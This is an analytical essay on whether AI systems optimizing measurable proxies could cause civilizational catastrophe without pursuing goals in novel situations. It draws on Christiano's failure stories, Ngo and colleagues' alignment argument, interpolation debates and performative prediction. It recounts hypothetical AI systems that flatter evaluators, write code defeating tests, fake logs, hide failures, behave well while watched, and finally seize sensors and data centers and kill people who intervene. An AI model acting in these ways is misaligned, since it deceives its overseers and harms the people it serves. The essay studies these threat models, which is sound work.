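# Can optimizing measurable proxies cause catastrophe without any novel situation?

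## The interpolation objection and why some failure stories avoid it

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimize in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. For example, schools work to raise test scores when parents want their children to learn. Some artificial intelligence (AI) risk researchers argue that very capable systems could optimize proxies such as profit, engagement or reported satisfaction so thoroughly that a civilization would slowly lose the things the proxies stood in for. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote the best-known stories of this kind. Unlike most accounts of AI catastrophe, they do not seem to require a machine that meets unfamiliar conditions and then pursues a strange goal of its own. Many critics doubt that step because they think neural networks work only near their training examples.

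### Training, proxies and Goodhart's law

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers train it on examples. For each example, a program runs the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Language models are first trained this way, with the next word of a text as the correct answer. Often, though, people can't supply a correct answer and can only judge how well the system did. In reinforcement learning, the system therefore tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and the program adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded actions more frequent.

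A system's training distribution is the range of situations its training data come from, together with how often each occurs. Frequency matters because a situation that appears once in ten million examples will usually have little effect on the parameters. Engineers test a network on examples held back from training, but these usually come from the same distribution, so a good result is weak evidence of how the network will perform on a different one.

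A reward is nearly always a proxy, and test scores show what can go wrong with one. The true value, V, is what pupils understand, and the proxy, U, is their scores. As long as little depends on the scores, U is a decent guide to V, since pupils who understand more get more answers right. Suppose a government then ties school budgets to U. Better teaching raises U, but so do practice papers, drilling in multiple-choice tricks, and changing pupils' answers after the test. Some schools will use these easier methods, so scores will rise while parents learn less and less from them about the school.

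The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed the pattern in monetary policy. A regularity in the statistics, he wrote in 1975, "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know the law in a later wording by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A Goodhart effect, then, is the weakening or collapse of the link between U and V when someone optimizes U. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four types:

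- Regressional: choosing the highest proxy scores also selects for the proxy's error, so the top school in the table is partly a lucky one.
- Extremal: optimization pushes the world into states where the old link between proxy and true value no longer holds, as when pupils do nothing all year except practice papers.
- Causal: an intervention raises the proxy without acting on what made it track the true value, as when a teacher alters the marks.
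- Adversarial: an agent with other aims exploits the proxy, as when a school that wants the money enters only its strongest pupils.

The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* criticizes this sorting because the regressional type does not feel like anything the original law was about. The complaint has some merit. Goodhart described a collapse, but in the simplest regressional case a high score still predicts a higher V, just not as high as the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant nonetheless call the regressional type the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact measure.

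### The usual case for catastrophe

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) give a careful version of the standard argument in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They imagine a future system that is as capable as people at most intellectual work and is built roughly as companies build language models now. Its developers first train it at length on text and other data, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge outputs and a learned reward function stands in for their judgement.

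The failure that Ngo and colleagues describe begins with the reward. They recount a 2017 experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the human judges, so they rewarded it. Ngo and colleagues expect worse from systems that know a good deal about their training and their supervisors, since those systems could behave well most of the time and exploit a flaw only where they predict that nobody will notice.

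All of that can happen during training. Ngo and colleagues say that a system has internally represented goals if it represents possible outcomes, predicts which actions lead to them, and consistently picks actions that lead to some favored set of outcomes. If supervisors often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, the goal of convincing people earns more reward than the goal of telling them the truth, and training may instill the goal of convincing them. The argument also requires that this goal persist in situations unlike those of the human-feedback training. Ngo and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can fail outside the training distribution. It can become incompetent, which they call capability misgeneralization, or it can stay competent but work toward the wrong goal, which they call goal misgeneralization.

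Their small example of the latter is a simulated world in which agents earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key per box. During training, boxes outnumbered keys, so picking up every key helped them earn reward. When the experimenters reversed the proportions, the agents kept skilfully collecting keys they could no longer use. Ngo and colleagues cite InstructGPT as a sign that larger systems generalize in a similarly coherent way. OpenAI trained this language model to follow instructions in English, and it then followed instructions in French. In the rest of the paper, they assume that capable systems will have some goals of wide scope.

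The rest follows fairly quickly from the assumption. Influence and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with a misaligned goal has reason to seek them. It also has reason to behave well while people are watching and could retrain it. Once it detects that training is over, it would seek power more directly, perhaps by methods that no one saw in training. This last stage is a full case of out-of-distribution goal pursuit, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those it met in training. If learned goals did not survive the change of situation, the system would merely malfunction, which may be dangerous but would not involve it working against people.

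### The interpolation view

On the interpolation view, neural networks behave reliably only between or near their training examples, and so do not carry coherent goals into new situations. François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, has argued for the first of these claims since 2017. He states it most plainly in the *Future of AI* chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*, in the 2025 edition he wrote with Matthew Watson. He describes deep learning models as "big, parametric curves fitted to large datasets". On his account, the parameters are frozen after training, and the model is in effect a static database from which a user can retrieve stored patterns and blends of them. A network that has learned to recognize animals from a standard photo collection will label a leopard-print sofa a leopard. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT said that ten kilos of steel and one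 kilo of feathers weighed the same, because the internet is full of the trick question with equal weights. Chollet compares such a system to a student who has memorized three years of exam questions, whom a brand-new problem would distinguish from a student who understands the subject.

The objection rests on the manifold hypothesis. A photograph of a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, and nearly all points in that space are noise. Natural images lie on a thin, smooth, curved surface within it, called a manifold, and a network trained on enough points from that surface can interpolate between them. The publisher, Manning, therefore concludes in its summary of an earlier chapter, *Fundamentals of machine learning*, that these models "can only make sense of inputs that are very close to what they've seen".

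Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reach a similar conclusion from statistics and use it against fears of destruction by AI, which they regard as hyperbole. They point out that learning theory guarantees good performance on new data only if training, test and deployment data all come from one fixed distribution. Human societies do not produce data from a fixed distribution, so a small training error "provides no guarantee as to future performance". High scores on public tests may also reflect interpolation within known data, since the answers have often leaked into the training data.

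Neither work is a reply to Ngo and colleagues, but someone who holds the view would probably answer that both of their examples are close to the training data. The model that followed French instructions had already seen French in its first training on internet text. The key-collecting agents met the same boxes and keys in new proportions. A plan to seize power in the real world would be much further from the data, and on this view one should expect confident, disconnected errors there, like the leopard-print sofa, with no single purpose behind them.

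The objection needs a stronger claim than "no guarantee." Landgrebe and Smith's statistical point is that a network's behavior in new conditions can't be guaranteed. This leaves open whether the network would behave incoherently or competently do something nobody wanted. Only the stronger claim, that behavior becomes incoherent away from the training data, blocks the argument for goal pursuit, and that claim is empirical.

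The evidence has moved against the strongest form of the objection. Chollet and Watson write that a language model is "helpless" before a problem with no direct equivalent in its training data. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test for this kind of novelty, and The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling, ARC-3 and his path to AGI* reported that leading language models scored 0% on the second series. The third series, then in preparation, was to test whether a system can set and pursue goals in interactive environments. When it came out, the best model scored about half a percent, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Six months later, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reported 62.7% under its standard conditions. A defender can answer that developers keep widening the training distribution until it includes such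 tasks, and that working out what a puzzle requires falls well short of carrying one's own goal from training into the world. Both answers seem fair. The objection remains a serious doubt about one step of the argument, but it no longer plainly describes what the systems can do.

### The convex-hull reply

There is also a mathematical reply, which readers sometimes take to settle more than it does. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue that interpolation almost never happens with more than about a hundred dimensions. They use the textbook definition, under which a network interpolates when a new input lies inside the convex hull of the training data and extrapolates when it lies outside. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. For pins in a board, it is the area inside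 a rubber band stretched around them.

Their starting theorem concerns N points spread uniformly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the points' convex hull goes to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its boundary, so each new point tends to fall outside the hull of the earlier ones. At d = 100, the threshold is very roughly 11 trillion points. Their experiments used a million ImageNet training images, each with 150,528 dimensions. An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also concludes that high-dimensional learning requires extrapolation, even when the new data come from the same distribution as the old.

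Test images can fall outside the hull of the training images in a network's internal representations as well as in raw pixels. Balestriero and colleagues took the 512 numbers that a trained image network computes to summarize each ImageNet picture and kept a random selection of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images; with 20, 26% did; with 30, 1% did. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every test image lies outside the hull in the original pixels. The boundaries that a classifier draws between categories inside the hull extend beyond it, and the classifier relies on those extensions for new pictures.

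This refutes the claim that networks fail outside the convex hull, since image classifiers routinely work there. But Chollet and Watson mean interpolation along a manifold, which can take a network outside the hull. If you mark a hundred evenly spaced points on a circle and join neighbors to make a polygon, any new point on the circle lies outside the polygon. By the hull definition, reaching it requires extrapolation, even though it sits on a short arc between two marked points. A point can also be inside the hull but off the manifold. Averaging two handwritten digits pixel by pixel gives an image inside the hull that, according to Manning's summary, usually isn't a digit.

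The test images in these experiments also came from the same collections as the training images. Good performance on them is therefore not evidence of how networks behave in conditions that differ in kind from the training data, and the dispute over goals is about those conditions. Balestriero and colleagues end by asking for better geometrical definitions of interpolation and extrapolation. Until someone supplies a definition that predicts when networks fail, "near the training data" remains somewhat vague, and both sides can interpret it in their favor.

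### Granting the objection

If the interpolation view is correct as its proponents state it, the later steps of Ngo and colleagues' argument fail. The first step still holds, because a flaw in the reward is already present on the training distribution. In one of their hypothetical examples, developers reward a system for producing widely used software, and it gets more reward by designing addictive interfaces. Such a system could be competently doing what training favored, with ordinary users. Its training data also need not become outdated. Ngo and colleagues assume for simplicity that nobody updates the system after deployment, and Chollet's frozen database rests on the same assumption, but a firm can retrain its system every week on data from the previous week's customers.

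It is less clear whether an argument for catastrophe can avoid novel situations entirely. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents, links the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, because extremal effects arise when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. This extrapolation concerns the relationship between the proxy U and the goal V, which could break even while each network handles only familiar kinds of inputs. The harm from an addictive app is also far smaller than the ruin of a civilization. This leaves the question of whether any argument for catastrophe survives if the interpolation objection is granted in full.

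## The gradual failure stories, step by step

In Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, people have already put AI systems to work across much of the economy before anything goes badly wrong. He rejects the stock picture of a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else. Part I describes a slow loss of control ("going out with a whimper"), and Part II describes a collapse ("going out with a bang"). Both parts assume that researchers have failed at intent alignment, his name for building systems that try to do what people want.

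### Part I: getting what is measured

Part I begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work, or build a model that predicts his behavior and search for whatever makes him choose her. Both methods work because the result is easy to measure and arrives soon. Trial and error won't work for helping Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice, because no one can quickly measure whether her victory would lead to the kind of society he wants. The helper has to understand the question, and needs some of that understanding even to know what to learn from new data.

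Christiano lists more pairs like this, each with a proxy, U, and a true value, V. It is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, easier to raise someone's reported life satisfaction than to help them live a good life, and easier to increase wealth on paper than to increase real control over resources.

Institutions already favor goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning widens the gap between these goals and harder-to-measure ones, because a computer can test far more strategies and search through far more possible actions than any campaign manager. Christiano expanded on this step in 2021, in comments on Richard Ngo's critical post *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*. He said he was not assuming fiercer competition than today's, only that organizations with easily measured goals get more out of the technology and so come to control a growing share of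 resources. Ngo objected that crude targets work badly in practice, since a firm that maximizes revenue growth is more likely to go bankrupt than one that maximizes sustainable growth. Christiano answered that long-term survival and earnings are also easy to measure.

In the essay, people try to harness this power by building proxies for what they care about, but the proxies fail over time. Profit at first reflects what a company does for its customers, but eventually companies earn it mostly through customer manipulation, regulatory capture, extortion and theft. Advisers manipulate investors who want to change the world with their gains into believing that they have done so. Police forces reduce complaints and raise the reported sense of security by hiding their failures and coercing citizens. Legislation seems to help constituents because it has damaged their ability to see problems. Much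 of this involves manipulating the people who judge the results, which could count as causal or adversarial Goodhart.

For a while people notice such problems and fix them by improving the proxies or banning particular abuses. Then the system becomes too complex for people to work out the fixes themselves. They hand the job to methods that also work by trial and error, and those methods need their own easily measured target. If the target were, say, the number of scandals in the news, the repair system could meet it by keeping scandals out of the news. Eventually, millions of optimizers with simple goals collectively oppose any large reform.

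There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people sense a problem and push for reform, but without a clear target. A state that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Intellectuals disagree about whether the situation is bad, because people do get richer for a while and the trouble looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In the end, humans can no longer influence where their society goes, and their values are one rather weak force among many. In a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared this to a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates, sees nothing happen, and can't find out whom to hold accountable.

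Most of these steps take place in familiar conditions, if "familiar" means that a system's recent training data contain many examples of them. Selling things, canvassing voters and handling complaints happen every day and produce fresh data for retraining. The early repairs are also routine. The later steps are harder to classify, because a fast-changing economy may make last year's data a poor guide, and a reform large enough to threaten millions of systems will have happened rarely, if ever. The opposition to it could still be routine, since a lobbying system might fight the reform exactly as it fights every bill that would cost its client money. Christiano does not say whether he means this or something more deliberate.

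### How capable the systems must be

Ngo at first read Part I as a story about narrow systems, which do well on one measured task and understand little else. He doubted that such systems could do what the story requires. It seemed to him that a police system that deliberately suppressed evidence of its own failures, and overcame human objections to this, would be the usual kind of misaligned general intelligence.

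In a reply to *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, Christiano said that he had not meant narrow systems, and that the systems in both parts understand the world in detail. The trial and error comes from people, who choose between systems by their results without understanding how any of them works. He agreed that the parts differ in whether people get what they measure, which they do in Part I but not in Part II.

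The interpolation objection makes this choice difficult. A narrow system that engineers retrain every week doesn't need a goal that carries over to new conditions, but it may be too weak to carry out a years-long plan to capture a regulator. A system with broad understanding could carry out such a plan, but its developers can't train it on thousands of completed ten-year plans, so it would have to generalize from shorter ones. Christiano accepted a version of this point when he discussed A/B testing, in which a company shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the one that performs better. He said that doing this on a larger scale would push the world toward whatever the company selects for, but that it could steer the very long-term future only "once there is some kind of generalization".

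Christiano thought this kind of generalization was plausible. Useful tasks already involve preparing for the future and acquiring flexible influence, so a system that can plan over 100 days may well be able to plan over 10,000. Ngo was more doubtful because long tasks are often different from short ones. For example, reducing reported crime over ten minutes has very little to do with reducing it over ten years. If a system did manage long tasks, he expected it to do so through a general motive to follow instructions, which has no particular bias toward measurable goals. Christiano thought a motive to do whatever the instruction-giver would rate highly was just as natural, and that this motive would produce the failures of Part I.

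Christiano called the underlying questions about generalization wide open and empirical. He also thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 historical examples of one-year plans. If they did, more of the story would fall within the training distribution, though a decades-long plan to gain control would still fall outside it.

### Part II: influence-seeking systems

Part II of *What failure looks like* is an early version of the argument that Ngo, Chan and Mindermann later made. Training may produce some systems that seek influence, and these would score well because good performance is a way to gain influence.

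Christiano says he does not know how often training would find such systems. They might be common, because the goal people intended is a narrow target and many other goals lead to influence-seeking. But training changes a system gradually and could reach roughly the right behavior before the system was sophisticated enough to gain by faking it. Screening might not help, because if people give more power to systems that seem honest, seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks power.

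Influence-seeking systems at first make themselves useful by earning money for their owners and giving sensible policy advice. Eventually society depends so much on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then disrupts a few of them. Their failures add to the shock, and more and more systems move away from their training distribution and fail as well. The influence-seeking systems no longer gain influence by behaving well, so they stop. Humans could also lose control quietly. Military leaders might one day issue an order and find that nobody carries it out.

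The decisive step in Part II therefore happens outside familiar conditions. Some systems merely malfunction there, as the interpolation view predicts, but the influence-seekers pursue goals out-of-distribution, which that view rules out.

Christiano expects reality to be a mixture of the two parts, and he sees no clean line between a proxy that breaks down completely and a system that isn't pursuing the proxy at all. He also told Ngo that the gradual failure may end abruptly, unless people are too disorganized to put up a fight. He thought such disorganization fairly likely if a catastrophe happens. He similarly told Filan that the world would drift if people didn't push back much, but that there might be violent conflict if they did. So the purely gradual version depends on a weak human response as well as on bad proxies.

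### The 2021 story

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) gives a more detailed version of Christiano's scenario. He warns that alignment is harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expects, and he places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

The story opens with an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and construction sites, choose investments, and help design drones for the military. At first people can follow what is happening. Later they can't tell why one factory design is better than another, or what would decide a war between billions of drones, so they judge by results. Products sell, the numbers in investors' accounts go up, and cities survive in war games.

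In the early failures, an AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent results with no revenue behind them, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city as long as the messages coming out of it look good. People fix these problems fairly easily. They add a large penalty for any fraud discovered later, use the corrected figures when an audit turns out to be wrong, and check on the city by satellite. These steps stay within familiar conditions because the failures happen often enough to supply training data and the penalties feed back into training.

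In the interview with Filan, Christiano explained why such repairs might leave the real problem in place. He imagined an employee who cares only about a good performance review. If the manager reviews each week's work on its own, the employee may fake some numbers. The manager can respond by also counting whatever comes to light over the following month, so that faking numbers no longer helps. Each longer review period fixes every problem seen so far. Any remaining problem takes longer to surface or is more elaborate than those already seen, so it is hard to convince people that it exists.

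The record also doesn't show what the system has learned. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk at an alignment workshop, Christiano described ways to earn undeserved reward, from flattering the evaluator, to writing code that defeats the tests or false logs that hide errors, to tampering with a server so that a human investigator sees nothing wrong. When people catch and penalize one of these, the system may learn not to cheat, or it may learn to avoid only the kinds of cheating people are likely to detect. Either lesson prevents the penalized behavior, and Christiano said it was unclear which one training would produce. He added that if the problem is real, clear experimental evidence will probably appear in advance.

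In the story, people keep adding checks, but the world becomes too complex for them. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories. Chief executives can discuss their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points. When drones can rob and kidnap people without being traced to an owner, governments bring in new surveillance and liability rules, and every AI system's reward is changed to account for the harm. The rules work, although nobody really understands them. People are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Many are frightened, but no country can stop alone without becoming militarily irrelevant.

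Some AI systems still act as watchdogs. For a time they can explain real dangers, and people respond. But a system trained to find alarming things will always find some, and eventually nobody can tell its true warnings from its false ones. Auditors trained to be skeptical always report a problem they can't demonstrate in terms people would understand, while other auditors report that all is well.

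At the end, the systems for detecting problems break down completely, and no report shows it. Machines insert security holes into some sensors and destroy others. They seize data centers, replace the training data with permanent good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Every indicator looks perfect even though humans are dead or powerless.

Until the watchdogs fail, frequent retraining could plausibly keep the systems close to their training data, although Christiano centers the story on a transition of about three years, which would make this harder. The story ends with the systems permanently seizing the world's sensors, which they cannot have practiced in the real world because it can happen only once. They have learned to make things look good to people, and they now pursue that aim against those same people. This is out-of-distribution goal pursuit, even though the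 goal closely resembles the one people trained for.

Christiano later explained in a comment that he called this an "outer" failure story because it covers the "somewhat improbable" case in which the machines' intentions are all "natural generalizations of their training objectives". He considers this assumption one of the least realistic parts of the story. The appendix to *Another (outer) alignment failure story* describes two other possibilities. A system might care only about the data that enter its own training process, or it might have some arbitrary goal and behave well in order to gain power later. He would usually expect failure to come somewhat sooner in either case. Christiano is thus unsure which goal the machines would end up with, but they have one in all three versions, and someone with the interpolation view would reject all three.

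### The argument in five premises

Christiano tells stories and does not set out a formal argument. The following premises keep as much of the stories as possible while leaving out whatever the interpolation view would rule out:

1. The proxy omits things that matter to people.
2. Strong optimization of the proxy in familiar conditions pushes true value below the status quo baseline, which is its level before the optimization began.
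3. People do not correct this.
4. The losses become civilizational in scale and permanent.
5. None of these steps needs out-of-distribution goal pursuit.

Premises 1 to 4 together describe a catastrophe, and premise 5 is about the argument itself. If premise 5 is false, the danger may still be real, but the argument gives no new reason to worry to someone who thinks networks can't carry goals into new situations.

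Premise 1 is easy to accept. Christiano's pairs of goals illustrate it, and hardly anyone thinks that profit or reported satisfaction captures everything people want. But the premise alone does little to show that optimizing proxies can cause catastrophe. Schools have long used tests, and most pupils still learn something.

Premise 2 is stronger, and in one respect it goes beyond what Christiano claims. In the exchange under *Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI*, Ngo asked for reasons to think that the harms would outweigh the benefits. Christiano answered that this was mostly irrelevant to his point, which concerned who has relative influence over the very long term. He told Filan that he often thinks of existential risk as the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. By that standard, a society could become richer and happier than today's and still suffer an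 enormous loss, because it could have had so much more. The status quo baseline is stricter because it requires that people end up worse off than when they started, which excludes cases where the proxy merely leaves possible gains unrealized. An economy that runs mostly on manipulation and theft would probably meet that condition, but Christiano asserts that proxies lead to such an economy without deriving it.

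The stories support premise 3 by describing rivalry between states and a world too complicated to repair. Critics reply that societies have usually restricted technologies that harmed them. Rivalry is also relevant to premise 4, and Sam Clarke has since proposed specific mechanisms that could make the losses permanent. Some critics suspect, however, that losses become permanent only if AI systems seek power and resist correction. Such resistance would probably have to work in situations that training did not cover, so defending premise 4 this way could mean giving up premise 5.

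Christiano never asserts premise 5. He told Ngo that he was agnostic about whether AI systems would pursue the measured objectives or unrelated values, and that the difference didn't seem to matter much. Part II and the ending of the 2021 story violate the premise. Part I might satisfy it if engineers keep retraining the systems on recent data and people never resist hard enough to start a conflict. Even then, a society that AI systems have rebuilt several times might count as a novel situation, although every system in it was trained on data from the previous week.

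## What counts as a novel situation

Premise 5 claims that the gradual failure does not require a system that competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in its training. Whether this is true depends on what "unlike" means. On a strict reading, every deployed system leaves its training distribution, because the distribution includes how often each situation occurs, and those frequencies change every day. On a loose reading, any change counts as familiar if it is slow enough. A situation can be new in at least five ways, and the premise holds for some and fails for others.

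A hypothetical video service that recommends clips can illustrate all five. Its proxy, U, is the number of clips people watch to the end, and the true value, V, is whether they are later glad they spent the time. Every night for ten years, engineers retrain the recommender on that day's data.

### New inputs and new proportions

The most obvious kind of novelty is an input unlike any the system has seen. In year six, the service adds interactive films, in which viewers choose what happens next, and the recommender has no record of anyone watching one. The interpolation view predicts bad recommendations in cases like this. Here they don't last long, because the first viewers' choices enter the next night's training data. It remains unclear how different an input must be to count as new, since the convex hull turned out to be a poor test.

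Familiar inputs can also arrive in new proportions. Suppose teenagers are 2% of users at launch and 40% in year three. The recommender has processed data from teenagers before, but training adjusted its parameters mostly to suit adults, so its recommendations get worse until retraining gives teenagers more weight. Statisticians call this covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a media outlet that publishes inflammatory articles, attracts people with extreme views and loses its moderate readers. A recommendation system may score this as an improvement, because the remaining readers like what they get.

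New proportions were enough to mislead the key-collecting agents that Ngo and colleagues describe. A system can therefore pursue the wrong goal outside its training distribution, strictly defined, without meeting anything that a supporter of the interpolation view would call unfamiliar. So a defender of premise 5 should rely on the weaker claim that no network has to perform well on inputs far from its data, rather than claim that frequencies never change.

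### A changed link to true value

In year one, people mostly finish clips because they enjoy them. By year five, clip makers have learned to raise a question in the first second and hold back the answer until the last. Viewers still finish the clips, but many now feel cheated. Only the link between U and V has changed. The recommender still receives the same kinds of user histories and clip descriptions, and it correctly predicts who will watch to the end.

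This differs from what statisticians call concept shift, in which the probability of an outcome given an input, P(y|x), changes. For example, Krueger and colleagues mention evidence that people who have seen a fake news story find it more believable afterwards, and so are presumably more interested in similar ones. Here y is something the service records, such as a click. If people start to click on different things, the change appears in the next day's data and the retrained system adapts to it. But the service has no record of V, so if a click comes to be worth less to the person who makes it, nothing in the data changes, and the service's measured performance is better in year five than in year one.

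Someone who holds the interpolation view has no reason to doubt this step. The network is doing what that view says networks do well.

### Familiar decisions in an unfamiliar world

By year ten, most people get their news, their health advice and much of their companionship through the service. Local newspapers have closed, and young adults have never had to look for something to watch. No recommender has operated in such a society before. But the recommender's only inputs are still a user's history and a list of clips, and it returns a ranking, as it has done billions of times.

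Small daily changes can add up to a world like this without any day standing out. Suppose one kind of clip starts with 2% of viewing time, and its share grows each day by a thousandth of its previous value. The share is 2.9% after a year and about 77% after ten years, but it never rises by as much as 0.08 percentage points in a day. An engineer who only compares each day's data with the previous day's will never see a problem, though a comparison with a sample from year one would reveal it immediately.

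How much this kind of novelty matters depends on the system's inputs. The video recommender receives no information about the state of the world, so it can't react to it. The more capable systems in Christiano's stories would have information showing that they were working in a society that depended on them. A new state of the world would therefore also give them a new input, and the interpolation objection would apply again.

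No training data contain the ruin of a civilization, so every civilizational catastrophe involves a state of the world that is new to the systems. Premise 5 would be false by definition if it ruled out that kind of novelty, so it can only be about the separate decisions that lead to the catastrophe.

### Shifts that a system causes itself

The changes so far could have come from anywhere, but a recommender also changes the people it learns from. In a simpler case, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant may well default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. A prediction that nobody acts on changes nothing, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes slightly too far in saying that a model's predictions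 are performative whenever they concern people. But a recommender acts on its predictions all day.

Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed data distribution of standard learning theory with one that depends on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Retraining then becomes a loop in which engineers deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to those data, and deploy that one. A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have smaller errors when each is tested on the data its own deployment would produce.

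Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and their equations also fit the video service. Suppose cooking fans finish a cooking clip 70% of the time and other users 30% of the time. The recommender predicts 0.5 + θ for fans and 0.5 − θ for the others. Because it shows people more of what it expects them to finish, each prediction also changes behavior a little, so fans finish with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ and the others with probability 0.3 − 0.2θ. A model fitted to the original data has θ = 0.2. Once the service deploys it, fans finish 74% of the time, so the next night's training gives θ = 0.24. The night after gives 0.248, and the sequence settles at 0.25. The predictions are then exactly right for both groups, but the gap between them has widened from 40 to 50 percentage points, with fans finishing 75% of cooking clips and everyone else 25%.

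The optimal model, which has the lowest average squared error, is at θ = 1/3 rather than at this stable point. It predicts that fans will finish 83% of the time, and they actually finish 77%. Exaggerating the difference between the groups reduces error because it makes people easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, describe two ways to reduce error: learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means moving the data to where errors are smaller. Ordinary retraining involves only learning, though in the example it moved the fans from 70% to 75% as a side effect.

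Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which the loop settles. Let ε measure how strongly the data react to a change in the parameters, β how sharply the slope of the error function can change, and γ how strongly that function curves upwards. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the loop converges if ε is smaller than γ/β. If people react too strongly, it may never settle. For example, a traffic app that predicts a clear road can send everyone onto it, then predict a jam and empty the road, and keep alternating. In a simulation with real credit data, where loan applicants adjusted their records to suit the bank's model, retraining converged within a few rounds when the applicants reacted weakly and diverged when they reacted strongly.

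The theorem does not cover the ten-year example. It requires an error function with a single bowl-shaped minimum, which neural networks generally lack. It also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but the service's users remember ten years of clips. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data depend on the past, and retraining can converge in those too. The mathematics therefore gives no reason to expect endless drift and is consistent with a society that changes for some years and then stops changing.

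The point where it settles may not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there never contradict the model. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were generally impossible, since people would react to them. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that there is always an efficient way to find predictions that are still correct on average, even within many subgroups, after people have reacted. But it also proves that such predictions can be as bad as possible. For example, a bank might predict a 50% risk for every applicant and charge them all a rate at which half of them default. The forecast would be accurate but useless for telling who will default, while a different model might have led to outcomes that were easy to predict. Perdomo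 adds that someone who looked only at the data might conclude that the model had no influence and was just a very good predictor. Ten years of accurate predictions would therefore not be evidence that the video service had left its users' tastes unchanged.

### Steering without a plan

Krueger and colleagues asked when a learning system begins to exploit its own influence. They introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for cases in which an algorithm's behavior changes the distribution of its own inputs. A crash predictor trained in summer undergoes an ordinary shift when it is used on snowy roads. A collision alarm causes a shift itself by making drivers brake in time, which is desirable. The shift is undesirable when a system scores better because it has changed the task. For example, a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by learning more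 about its users or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

A system rewarded in training only for its current step normally has no incentive to do this, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this holds. In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers that average zero, so zero was the best guess for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one number removed the randomness from the other at the next step, which made the current error larger and later errors smaller. Learners with ordinary training kept guessing zero.

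The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often moved to the option with the delayed benefit. This happened without any planning, because the procedure copied whichever learners had done well, including those whose earlier choices happened to make their later task easier. In another test, Q-learning, a standard method, showed the same problem without any such selection. It was supposed to consider only immediate reward, but in three of five runs it chose the option with the delayed benefit 80 to 90% of the time.

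They also built a toy news recommender, designed so that users became more interested in any topic it put at the top and came back more often if they liked what they saw. Over 20 trials, population-based training raised accuracy faster, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and faster changes in the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Only learners with an accuracy above 60% caused the extra shift, and weaker learners under population-based training caused less shift than ordinary ones. The researchers tried to prevent steering by rotating learners between copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

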